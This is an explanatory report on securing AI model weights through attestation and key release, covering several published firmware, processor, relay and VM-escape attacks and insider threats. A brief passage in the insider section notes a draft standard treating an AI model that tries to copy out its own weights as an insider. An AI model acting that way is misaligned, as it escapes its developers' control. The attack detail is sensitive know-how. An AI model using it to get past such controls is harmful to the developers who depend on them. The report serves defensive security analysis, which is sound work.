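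A program can also stay approved after someone finds a flaw in it. Suppose the owner replaces version 3 of the loading program because of a bug but leaves the old hash in the policy. An attacker who kept a copy of version 3 can start it, exploit the bug and receive the weight key, even though every measurement in the report is accurate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". To prevent it, the owner has to remove the old hash as soon as the servers run version 4.

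Removing the hash affects only later requests. A server that already has the weight key can keep using it, so the owner must also stop any servers still running version 3. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key service. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load weights. That would be practical for a deployment that loads weights once a week, but a large fleet that replaces servers throughout the day would need the service online most of the time.

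### The workload and the firmware beneath it

A key policy can test only what the attestation report contains. Some measurements describe the owner's operating system and programs (the workload), and others describe the server's firmware and hypervisor (the platform). An owner who sees a list of matching hashes may assume it covers both, even if it covers only one.

AWS's key policies check only the workload, so a customer can't make the release of a weight key depend on a particular version of the server's BIOS or BMC firmware. For instances, the policies can check the three registers that describe the customer's image. For enclaves, Anjuna's *AWS Nitro Cryptographic Attestation*, a vendor's guide, says they can check hashes of the enclave image, the kernel, the application and the role of the instance that started the enclave.

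Confidential virtual machines instead reduce the need to trust the platform's firmware. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so altered boot firmware or a malicious hypervisor should be able to read only encrypted data. The verifier then needs evidence about the processor and the virtual machine, but not about every component on the board.

This evidence can come from a company other than the cloud. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* describes reports whose certificates lead back to AMD, the maker of the processor. They include a measurement of the instance's initial boot code, which NitroTPM replaces with a constant. Google Cloud supports three such processor features, which differ in where the measurements are kept:

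| Processor feature | Virtual machine's first firmware | Boot loader, kernel and later code |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV | Google's virtual TPM | Google's virtual TPM |
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD's security processor | Google's virtual TPM |
| Intel TDX | Intel's TDX module | Intel's TDX module |

The firmware in the middle column is a program that Google supplies to start the virtual machine. It is separate from the firmware on the circuit board. Google signs a statement of the expected hash, so a customer can confirm that the firmware is Google's release. The customer can't tell from the hash whether that release is safe.

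ANSSI concluded in October 2025 that customers could not attest every boot stage of the confidential virtual machines then on offer. Cloud companies often didn't let customers review the first firmware or the virtual TPM's code, and customers couldn't always sign the boot loader or kernel with their own certificate. The checks also usually stopped once the kernel had started, so they didn't cover the program that handles the data. Intel TDX removes the need to trust Google's virtual TPM, but the other limits depend on what the cloud company lets its customers inspect and change. ANSSI says customers with the expertise can already avoid these limits on bare-metal servers.

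The owner also needs evidence about the accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to deliver the weights:

- The accelerator attests for itself and receives the key. The host only forwards encrypted data, so altered host software can't read the weights.
- An isolated program on the main processor receives the key, decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. The verifier then has to check both.
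- The accelerator has no such protection, so the weights travel to it unencrypted. The owner has to rely on the processor or hypervisor to keep other software away from the connection.

NVIDIA's design requires evidence from the processor, the GPU and the virtual machine, all tied to the same nonce. The verifier rejects unexpected firmware and GPUs in an unapproved state. For Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds separate expected values for the workload's image and the rules under which it runs. Neither version lists the BMC or the network card as a source of evidence.

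Somebody also has to calculate the expected hash of the workload. If the cloud company builds the image and supplies the hash, a match shows only that the server runs the cloud company's build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The developer can then inspect the source, build the image and compare its hash with the one the cloud company supplied.

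### Who checks the report

Google acts as its own verifier when it protects its storage systems. It says that with Caliptra, the conditions for releasing storage keys can include a chip's hardware identity and the integrity of its firmware, and that a machine with unintended firmware can't get the keys it needs to decrypt stored data. AWS's customers can't themselves make the release of keys depend on the platform's own firmware.

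However, Google's key service gives these keys to storage service instances, which decrypt a file for any server with permission to read it. This check therefore doesn't determine which accelerator server receives a model's weights. Google's account also doesn't mention weights.

AWS holds the key and checks attestation reports against a policy that the customer writes. This saves the customer from writing a verifier, but the customer has to trust AWS to apply the policy. Anyone who can edit the policy can also give another machine access to the key. Microsoft Azure has a comparable feature, secure key release, which provides a key only to an environment that passes attestation. ANSSI says that a customer who uses the cloud's own key service has to trust the cloud company explicitly. Supplying the key from outside doesn't change this, because the cloud company still has to use the key.

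A developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, so that the cloud company can't release the key by changing a setting. The developer then has to protect the key, secure a connection across the internet and write code that validates reports correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the last task difficult, and warn that if the code checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker could replace the program with a malicious one and still pass the check.

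ANSSI adds that a separate key service creates another way for the whole system to fail. If the cloud and the key service are each unavailable 0.1% of the time, independently, at least one of them is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 for the cloud alone. The effect on hosted models may be milder, because servers that have already loaded the weights can keep running and only new or restarted servers have to wait.

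Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe running the key service in the same kind of isolated environment as the model, so the key never exists outside one. They say RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand state-backed attackers, effectively require this. Some isolated environments, however, have no permanent storage. A key service could hold the key in encrypted memory and never shut down, but if every copy of the service stopped at once, the key would be lost. The owner would need either several copies of the service in different places or another protected copy of the weights.

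Third parties offer both verification and key storage. Intel runs a verification service that can check a processor and an NVIDIA GPU together, which Intel says is more secure than checking the GPU alone. To check the GPU, the service can send the evidence to NVIDIA's verifier and include the answer in its own result. A developer who uses Intel's service therefore depends less on the cloud company but still depends on NVIDIA.

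NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a working system that uses one product from Fortanix, a security company, for attestation and another to release keys. Using one supplier is simpler than combining two, but a dishonest administrator or a serious flaw at Fortanix might affect both products. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats its design doesn't address.

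The source of the expected values matters as much as the choice of verifier. In NVIDIA's Kubernetes design, the company that operates the servers helps register these values. A developer who distrusts that company should confirm the values independently before the key service uses them.

### Anthropic's trusted loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a version of this design that the company was developing for its own models. The software that serves a model changes often, and each release would normally need a new approved measurement. Anthropic therefore puts the decryption in a small program called the loader, which runs in its own virtual machine. The rest of the serving software is untrusted and handles only encrypted data.

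The loader looks like an accelerator to the other software. It decrypts the weights, passes them to the real accelerator and returns encrypted results. Because the loader doesn't depend on the model's architecture, Anthropic can change the model or most of the serving software without changing the loader's measurement.

The accelerator must still run new programs, and a malicious one might copy the weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. The measurement therefore stays the same when programs change, but it doesn't identify every program that handles the weights. Somebody who misused the build system's signing key could run a malicious program under an approved loader, and the key server would still receive the expected hash.

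The key server releases the decryption keys only if a TPM's report shows an isolated loader, approved code and disabled debugging. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this is a physical TPM on the server or a virtual one inside the loader's virtual machine. A physical TPM could report the host's firmware, whereas a virtual TPM's measurements would normally start with the virtual machine's own firmware.

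In June 2025, Anthropic didn't yet consider the technology for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator well established. Until then, it planned to rely on its cloud suppliers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, so a malicious hypervisor could have defeated the loader's isolation. Anthropic was also exploring arrangements in which other organisations validate the code and run independent key servers. These would reduce the need to trust Anthropic but would not protect against a malicious hypervisor.

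### Systems in use and published designs

The documents describe systems at different stages, and they differ in whether the platform's firmware affects the release of a key:

| Company | What receives the key | Does the platform's firmware count? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Storage service instances | Yes | Part of Google's own infrastructure |
| AWS | Customers' instances and enclaves | Customers can't set it as a condition | Available to customers |
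| NVIDIA | Confidential virtual machines with GPUs | Processor and GPU evidence | Design with a commercial implementation |
| Anthropic | Its model loader | Not specified | Under development in June 2025 |

None of these documents states that a company releases a frontier model's weights only to hosts with attested firmware. AWS lets customers make access to a weight key depend on a measured image in all its commercial regions, but that doesn't show that a particular developer does this for its best model. Anthropic called its work early and said it was too soon to predict what designs or features would follow. A company might also use such controls without disclosing them, since the details could help an attacker.

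Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) presents the joint paper as a more detailed version of RAND's brief advice to protect weights with confidential computing. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it may seem.

AWS's statements about staff access concern what AWS itself can reach, though they can also sound like promises about key release. The company says its employees can't reach customers' data, and AWSInsider reported in 2024 that one of its goals for AI was that the infrastructure operator must have no ability to access model weights. Both statements would remain true even if a customer's key service released the weight key to every instance that requested it, without attestation.

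## How a tampered server can still pass the check

A key service that releases weights only to attested servers relies on the attestation being true. A tampered server can pass if the code that checks its firmware has a flaw, if the attacker can produce genuine signatures, or if another machine answers on its behalf. It can also pass if the tampered part is one that no root of trust measures. The demonstrations below used commercial servers and processors, so they apply only in part to the cloud companies' own security chips.

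### A signature check that trusted the image's own table

Supermicro sells server boards whose BMCs should install new firmware only if it has a valid signature. In *Broken Trust*, a post for the security firm Binarly, Ivanov (2025) shows how that check could fail. Each firmware image contains a table of its own regions, which the BMC used to decide which data the signature should cover. An attacker could change the table so that the BMC checked the signature against a genuine copy of the code, stored in an unused part of the image, and then installed altered code that the signature didn't cover.

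NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro announced a patch in January 2025. Ivanov bypassed the patch on one board (CVE-2025-7937) and found a similar flaw (CVE-2025-6198) on another, the X13SEM-F, which has a BMC root of trust. He installed an altered BMC kernel on the X13SEM-F and confirmed through a debugging connection that it ran. The root of trust didn't stop the altered kernel because it checked only the bootloader at startup. He could also install an older firmware version on this board, although Supermicro lists rollback prevention among the functions of its root of trust.

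The attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC, which an intruder might obtain over the network. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, an attacker could also trick a legitimate administrator into installing the image. Either route gives the attacker lasting control of the BMC and a way into the main operating system. Supermicro lists nearly 100 affected boards and modules for CVE-2025-6198 and about 30 for CVE-2025-7937, and says it knows of no malicious use. It rates both flaws 7.2 out of 10, but The Hacker News (2025) gives medium scores of 6.4 and 6.6.

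Supermicro's next patches failed too, and Ivanov (2026) describes in *Have you patched?* how Binarly bypassed them. He concluded that the final patches, from January 2026, fix the flaws, but he found two remaining weaknesses. On the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control might bypass them. Supermicro also kept its old signing keys, so flawed images still have valid signatures. The two boards he tested reject those images only because the new checks don't accept their layout.

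Ivanov defeated a signature check and didn't test remote attestation. A separate chip that hashes the BMC's entire flash would record a different hash for the altered firmware. A verifier with a list of exact hashes would reject it, but one that checks only the version number could accept it. The Open Compute Project's boot specification, by Kelly and colleagues, addresses the underlying weakness by requiring unchangeable code to authenticate firmware at every boot. It warns against relying on a check made only during updates, because an attacker who gets past that check once can remain on the server.

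### Genuine signatures from the wrong people

A perfect signature check still accepts malicious firmware if the attacker has the signing key. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, describe three leaks of private keys for Boot Guard, the firmware check built into Intel's processors:

- In October 2022, somebody published firmware source code that included five Boot Guard keys. The leak affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.
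- In April 2023, a ransomware group published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including four keys that affected 116 devices.
- In early 2025, Binarly learned of two keys inside a firmware update for Clevo devices and found 15 Gigabyte firmware images that relied on them.

The maker can't easily replace a firmware signing key when each device has a hash of the key data in its fuses. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani were still finding firmware that depended on older leaked keys. Kelly and colleagues recommend using the key that matches the fused hash only to sign other keys, which then sign the firmware. The maker can keep the first key offline and replace the others if they leak.

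Makers also ship test keys by mistake. In 2024, Binarly found devices whose master key for checking operating system loaders was labeled "DO NOT TRUST". About 10% of the firmware in Binarly's collection contained a test key like this, and the private half of one such key had already leaked. On some Supermicro servers, the BMC's root of trust also accepted a key with that label. Binarly (2024) ran the firmware in an emulator and found that a signature from any one of several keys, including the test key, was enough to pass the check.

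Supermicro disputed the finding, saying that nobody had leaked the key and that the company protects it as well as a production key. Binarly agrees that there was no leak but doubts that the key is that well protected. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* rates the risk as critical, but the attack would work only if somebody obtained the private key, and outsiders can't check how well Supermicro guards it.

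Google's security team found that AMD processors checked microcode patches using an example key from a NIST publication. The key was public, so Google could forge updates that the processors accepted. An attacker with high privileges on a server could use a forged update to change how instructions behave. If the attacker loads it after boot, the measurements taken during boot won't include it. AMD's first advisory covered its EPYC server processors, a later one added its Ryzen desktop line, and AMD issued updates for both.

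Measured boot limits the harm from a stolen firmware key, because altered firmware has a different hash even if its signature is valid. This protection disappears if the verifier accepts anything signed with the expected key. An AWS customer that checks only the NitroTPM register for approved signers takes this risk with its own image. Kelly and colleagues recommend also measuring which keys approved the firmware. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, a design document for a BMC chip, includes this measurement so that a verifier can detect firmware approved with a publicly known development key. The measurement doesn't help after a production key leaks, because the recorded key is still the expected one.

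### Disturbing the root of trust inside a processor

An attacker with physical access may not need a signing key. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside AMD's server chips. It manages the memory encryption keys of confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. The researchers briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage while its boot ROM was checking a public key. When the timing was right, the ROM accepted their key instead of AMD's and ran their firmware.

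The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 EPYC processors, the only generations that then supported this kind of virtual machine. It didn't depend on a firmware bug, so AMD couldn't stop it with an ordinary patch.

An attacker who installed altered firmware on a host could decrypt the memory of its virtual machines. The customer's check would still pass, because the report measures the virtual machine's initial state, which the altered firmware leaves unchanged. An attacker could also extract the signing key from a processor, even one from outside the target's data centre, and use it to forge reports on another computer.

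AMD had tied these signing keys to firmware versions, using a chain of hashes like the one in the earlier Titan example. For a single component, the secret for version v comes from hashing a top secret 255 − v times:

`secret(v) = H^(255 - v)(secret(255))`

This should prevent old firmware from getting newer versions' secrets, but the boot ROM reads the version number from the firmware's signed header. Once it accepts the attacker's signature, it also accepts whatever version number the attacker wrote there. Buhren and Krachenfels chose 255, which let them calculate valid keys for every possible firmware version on their Zen 3 processor. Requiring patched firmware therefore doesn't exclude an attacker who has already extracted these secrets.

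They proposed deriving the keys from a hash of the code, as DICE does. The attacker's firmware would then get different keys, but so would every genuine update. They also suggested circuits that detect voltage changes and boot code that repeats its checks. OpenTitan takes the same approach by using widely separated values for "true" and "false". None of these measures gives complete protection, because nobody has a model of every possible fault and electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without disturbing the power supply. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to give an official statement.

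Researchers have since stolen attestation keys without disturbing a processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used an interposer on the memory connection of servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors to recover a key that certifies a processor's attestation keys. This let them sign reports for software running without any protection. The machines had Intel's fully trusted status, so current firmware hadn't prevented the theft.

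Intel (2025) says the research also concerns its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and that its protections still don't cover such physical attacks. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't use microcode to change the memory encryption of existing processors.

A stolen key identifies only one processor, but a verifier can't tell that a report came from a compromised key (Keysight, 2025). The attacker can therefore use the stolen key to deceive every verifier that accepts that processor's reports, until somebody discovers the theft and blocks the processor.

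### Answers from another machine

In a relay attack, a tampered server forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine and returns that machine's answer. The answer has a fresh nonce, a valid signature and correct measurements, but the measurements are of the genuine machine rather than the tampered server.

Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, alongside processor evidence forged with a stolen Intel key. Two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without hardware protection.

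NVIDIA's key-release design ties the reports from the processor, the GPU and the virtual machine to the same nonce. This makes it harder to combine old reports, but an attacker can still forward the nonce to a GPU in another building. The verifier therefore also needs evidence that the processor and the GPU are connected. Measured software on the processor could provide this evidence by setting up an encrypted session with the GPU and checking the GPU's certificate itself. The verifier can trust that evidence only if the processor's report is genuine, and the researchers had forged that report.

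A tampered server that only relays the check to a genuine machine can't decrypt a weight key that the key service encrypts for that machine. The attack is more dangerous where passing the check is enough to admit a server to a fleet, because the scheduler might then send the tampered server a job, or a storage service might send it decrypted weights.

Google's policies make relay harder by listing the hardware identity of every root of trust in a machine. An answer from another machine's chip would fail, but a technician could in principle move the listed chip to another board and forward its answers. Chuang and colleagues describe a similar approach among blockchain services, several of which are starting to accept only processors known to be in physically secure places. A less strict version checks that the hardware is in a recognised cloud without identifying each processor.

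### Hardware that nothing measures

The server does not measure any firmware on an interposer on the memory bus during boot, so its report can be correct while somebody copies the traffic. The microcontroller that Buhren and Krachenfels used against AMD's processor, which also fits inside a standard server enclosure, would not appear in a list of the server's firmware hashes either.

A malicious PCIe device could read host memory directly, and the checks described by Google and Microsoft challenge only the devices on a list. Google therefore relies partly on its motherboards, which omit connectors and debug ports that an attacker could use and can signal when something is inserted into or removed from a bus connector. Google also configures the IOMMU to block unauthorised memory access and is adding encryption to PCIe connections. These measures would make an implant harder to install and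 less useful, but Google gives no test results.

Some of the server's own parts may also escape measurement, such as the CPLDs in NVIDIA's GB200 rack, which have no separate security chip. Kelly and colleagues include CPLDs among the devices whose firmware a server should authenticate. An attack through an altered CPLD is plausible, but none has been demonstrated in the research described here.

### Firmware left by an earlier tenant

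Bare-metal servers give attackers legitimate access to the hardware. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) warns that dozens of customers could use the same server in turn, each with direct control of it.

Eclypsium, a firmware security company, tested this on IBM's SoftLayer cloud and named the attack Cloudborne. TechRadar's *Researchers compromise bare-metal cloud servers* reports that the company rented a Supermicro server, which it already knew from earlier research was vulnerable, and changed its BMC firmware. An attacker could use such a change as a backdoor against the server's next customer, according to SecurityWeek.

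IBM released a firmware update and classified the flaw as low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*. Eclypsium considered the flaw much more serious. Tech Monitor quotes Eclypsium as saying it still had unauthorised access on 26 February 2019, after IBM had reportedly reinstalled the firmware. An Eclypsium executive told Data Center Knowledge that IBM had not been careful about wiping firmware between customers, and that any cloud provider could have the same problem.

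Cloudborne is evidence of the danger when a provider doesn't reliably check firmware between customers, but it doesn't show that an attacker can defeat such a check. Google checks a bare-metal server's firmware between customers, and AWS's Nitro Controller checks it at each reset, so an attacker would also have to get past those checks.

### From commercial hardware to the hyperscalers' designs

None of these demonstrations attacked AWS's Nitro Controller, Google's Titan or Microsoft's Cerberus. The SoftLayer test used a server in IBM's working cloud, but that server was commercial hardware. The published Caliptra flaws come closest to the hyperscalers' own work, since Microsoft and Google helped design Caliptra.

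The Supermicro bypass doesn't apply directly to Cerberus. Supermicro's BMC checked its own updates, whereas Cerberus checks firmware from outside the processor that will run it. Cerberus also takes the list of regions to hash from a separate signed manifest, so editing a table inside the firmware wouldn't change what it checks. The code that reads the manifest could still have a different flaw.

Attacks on AMD and Intel processors apply more readily to cloud servers, because cloud companies buy the same products. A security chip such as Titan may help against part of the AMD attack. The AMD Secure Processor loads its firmware from the flash chip that also holds the main boot firmware, so a security chip in front of that flash could reject an altered image. A technician might get around this with an interposer. No chip on the cloud company's board can stop someone from extracting a signing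 key from an EPYC processor bought elsewhere.

Hyperscalers also run some servers that other companies designed. Google says its X4 instances use a third-party design, so it routes their management traffic through its own hardware and doesn't rely on the other company's login or encryption. This would make a vulnerable BMC harder for an intruder to reach, but it wouldn't correct a faulty firmware check inside the BMC.

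### What each attack costs

The cost in the table excludes the work of finding the flaw, which takes skill and may take months. Published research can reduce that work for later attackers.

| Attack | Access | Reported cost or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro update bypass | Remote administrator rights on the BMC, or an administrator who can be tricked | An altered firmware image |
| Forged AMD microcode | High privileges on the server | A forged update |
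| Firmware left for the next tenant | A rented bare-metal server | A "nominal" rental fee |
| Voltage attack on AMD's security processor | Physical access to the host, or to any affected processor for key theft | About $42 in equipment, and under four hours to prepare one tested system |
| Theft of Intel attestation keys | Physical access to a server and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 in equipment |
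| Firmware signed with a leaked key | The key and a way to install the firmware | Depends on how the attacker gets the key |
| Added or altered hardware | Physical access, or a place in the supply chain | No reliable figure |

Remote attacks are the easiest to repeat across a fleet, because an intruder with administrator rights on many BMCs can send each one the same image. The equipment for physical attacks no longer costs enough to be a useful barrier. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of a memory interposer setup at about $170,000, while theirs cost less than $1,000. Reaching the server is harder because data centres control entry and watch the people inside, but technicians are already allowed in. Plugging in a prepared device may take only a few minutes, although Buhren and Krachenfels needed hours to prepare their first attack on a particular system.

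A supplier can alter many servers before they reach any data centre. An outsider with leaked signing keys has some of the same power, because they can make firmware that appears to come from the manufacturer. But they still have to install it, whereas the manufacturer can do so on the production line.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on which processors the verifier accepts. If it accepts any genuine processor of a particular model, an attacker can buy one, extract its key in private and forge reports from anywhere. If it accepts only listed processors in a known data centre, the attacker has to steal the key from one of them, which requires access to the building or to the processor before it was installed.

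## How weights can leak from a server that booted correctly

Even if a server boots exactly the approved firmware, attests to it accurately and receives the key to the weights, the weights can still be stolen. An intruder may exploit a flaw in the approved code while it runs, or someone with legitimate authority over the server may take the weights. In either case, the thief can often send them out over a connection that the server is allowed to use.

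### A flaw in approved BMC firmware

A measurement identifies a piece of code but doesn't show whether the code is safe. The firmware company AMI supplies MegaRAC, BMC software that server makers build into their products. In March 2025, the security firm Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets a remote attacker bypass MegaRAC's authentication. According to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

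AMI had patches ready on 11 March, when there was no evidence of exploitation, according to The Hacker News (2025). The affected products included servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack. On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that no BMC flaw had appeared in the catalogue before. None of these accounts identifies the victims or mentions stolen model weights.

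A server with the vulnerable firmware could have passed attestation throughout those 106 days, because the firmware was genuine and its hash would have been on any list of approved versions that nobody had updated. An attacker who logs in through the flaw doesn't have to change the flash chip's contents, so a second attestation would have passed too.

An attacker who controls the BMC still has to reach the weights. Restarting the server into a different operating system changes the measurements, so a key service should refuse to release the key. The attacker would do better to find a way from the BMC into the running system. Censys warns that BMC firmware has full access to system resources, but how much host memory it can reach depends on the board. To restrict this access, AWS's Security Chip puts a firewall between the BMC and the main processors.

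### Escapes from containers and virtual machines

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one server and rely on software to keep them apart. Containers are the lighter form of separation, in which the programs share one operating system kernel. Wiz, a cloud security company, found a flaw (CVE-2025-23266, severity score 9.0) in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container with a three-line build file could use the flaw to gain full control of the host. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes a CISA assessment from 18 July 2025 that found no exploitation. *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a time-of-check gap in the same toolkit, with a severity score of 8.5.

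Wiz advised companies to add a stronger barrier, such as virtualization, rather than rely on containers alone, SC Media reported. But several escapes from virtual machines that run on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, also emerged in 2026. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes one, named Januscape, whose underlying bug had been in the code since 2010. Most servers run that code only for nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another.

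Paulos Yibelo, an independent researcher, found another escape, PwnEscape, in the part of the Linux kernel that handles network traffic. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains how it works:

1. A virtual machine sends a 28-byte packet, 20 bytes of which are the header, and leaves the host to fill in the checksum.
2. Data attached to the packet tells the host to write the checksum over the field that holds the header's length.
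3. The host checked the header before this change and doesn't check it again. It now treats the header as 60 bytes long.
4. The host copies 60 bytes into its reply. The last 32 come from neighbouring host memory.

The flaw is a time-of-check gap in code that booted correctly. At 32 bytes per packet, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 31 billion packets. A single packet could be enough to copy a decryption key, but the attacker would need some luck for the key to be next to the packet. Yibelo says he could also use the flaw in his laboratory to make controlled changes to the host's memory, which would be faster and more dangerous.

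Yibelo first reported the flaw to Vercel, a company that runs customers' code in small virtual machines. According to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, Vercel runs them with KVM on bare-metal AWS servers. The attack therefore broke through Vercel's KVM layer, and it isn't evidence of an escape from AWS's Nitro Hypervisor. Nitro's boot checks could have worked perfectly on those servers without affecting the attack.

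A third flaw let researchers read far more. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that they read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory from a virtual machine. At two bytes per parameter, that much memory could hold a model with about 63 billion parameters.

| Flaw | Became public | Severity | What an attacker gains | Evidence of use in attacks |
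|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085 | March 2025 | 10.0 | Control of the BMC without valid credentials | Yes, according to CISA in June 2025 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | Control of the host from a container | None by 18 July 2025 |
| PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 | October 2026 | 9.3 | Host memory, and possibly control of the host | None confirmed in the first reports |
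| KVM on AMD hosts, CVE-2026-99312 | November 2026 | Not stated | Host memory | Demonstrated by researchers |

The largest models are less exposed to these escapes than the scores suggest, because they fill whole servers, which may host no other customer's virtual machines. The danger is greater for smaller models on shared hosts and for services that run customers' code on the machine that holds the weights.

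### Reboots, fresh attestation and revocation

Repeating attestation doesn't detect an intruder who has changed only the server's memory. A forced reboot clears the intruder's code from memory, and the server must pass attestation again before it gets the weight key. The operator also has to reset the BMC, because on many boards it keeps running while the rest of the server restarts.

But if the flaw is still there, the intruder can break in again, so a reboot is most useful after the operator has installed the patch and removed the old version's hash from the attestation policy.

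The AMI flaw shows why operators may delay removing the old hash. AMI released its patch on 11 March to the server makers, which had to build it into their own firmware, and The Hacker News quotes Eclypsium's warning that installing it requires downtime. An operator who removed the old hash that day would have had no approved firmware for some servers, while waiting would have meant still giving keys to machines with a known flaw. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists 16 July, 127 days after the patch's release, as the deadline for action under CISA's catalogue.

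Live updates avoid most of the downtime, but the verifier then needs evidence beyond the boot measurements that the patch is in place.

Regular reboots also limit how long an intruder can stay hidden. If every server restarts once a week and break-ins happen at random times, an intruder whose code is only in memory has an average of three and a half days before a restart removes it. That is enough time to steal a model, since copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Reboots work better against an intruder who wants to keep watching prompts or wait for the next model.

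### People with legitimate power over the server

Anyone who can get malicious firmware signed or add its hash to the attestation policy can get the weights without exploiting any flaw. So can the staff who run the inference software. They can add a function that writes the weights to a log, and if the new version goes through the normal approval process, the server will attest to it accurately.

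The usual defence is to require two people for each of these actions. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, call for this in operations that involve protected models or their keys. They suggest enforcing it with cryptography, for example by splitting a key between two people. A simple way to do this uses a random string, share A, that is as long as the key:

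`share B = key XOR share A`

`key = share A XOR share B`

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Either share alone is indistinguishable from random data, so one dishonest employee learns nothing about the key, but two who cooperate can still recover it.

Companies can also reduce the number of people with access, but RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them is in the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. As a compromise, RAND suggests restricted interfaces that let researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

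Approving each program separately may not be enough either. Thiergart and colleagues describe composition attacks, which combine individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. For example, one operation might load part of the weights into a buffer and another might send a buffer's contents to the host as ordinary output. The server needs both to do its job. The draft suggests having the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations, or merging operations into larger programs that reviewers have checked as a whole. It lists the practicality of both defences as an open question.

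The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy out its own weights as a kind of insider. Many of the defences against states would apply to such a model, but this version includes no measures specifically for it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's weights

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a 2025 post on LessWrong (an online forum used by many AI safety researchers), Habryka argues that staff at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which own the data centers, could take the weights of Anthropic's Claude models if a senior executive supported the theft.

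The charge is based on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published safety commitments. In the version then in force, Anthropic promised strong protection against several groups, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka inferred from Claude's availability in many cloud regions that its weights were in many ordinary data centres. An executive could give such a team physical access to a server in one of them and have the access logs altered, and the team could then read the weights from the hardware. Habryka also cites the paper on confidential inference that Anthropic wrote with Pattern Labs, and takes its recommendations as a sign that the data centres didn't yet meet them.

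Habryka estimated that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same security standard in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope because an update in May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders". He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners. He guessed that people who could log in to the machines but had no authorised access to the weights would find it quite difficult to extract them, though he wasn't confident.

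Much of the argument was then about whether a cloud company's executive counts as an insider. Habryka thought Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threat model, whereas Habryka and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the higher figure and said he would push for clearer wording. The definition of an insider affects whether Anthropic kept its promise, but not whether the theft would work.

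One forum participant gave a more technical reply, based on AWS's claim of "zero operator access". The participant argued that Nitro has no administrator account or maintenance command that reaches customers' data, that NCC Group confirmed this, and that standing next to a server is different from having access to what is on it. Another participant added that the weights run in a locked-down environment that receives keys only when needed. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

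There is fairly strong evidence that Nitro protects against an employee who tries to misuse AWS's own administrative tools. The evidence is much weaker for the team in Habryka's scenario, which could attack the hardware with a soldering iron instead of using those tools. NCC Group reviewed the design on paper and left out physical attacks. The interposer attack by Chuang and colleagues suggests that encrypted memory might not stop such a team. An executive with enough influence over the release process might also get a modified hypervisor signed.

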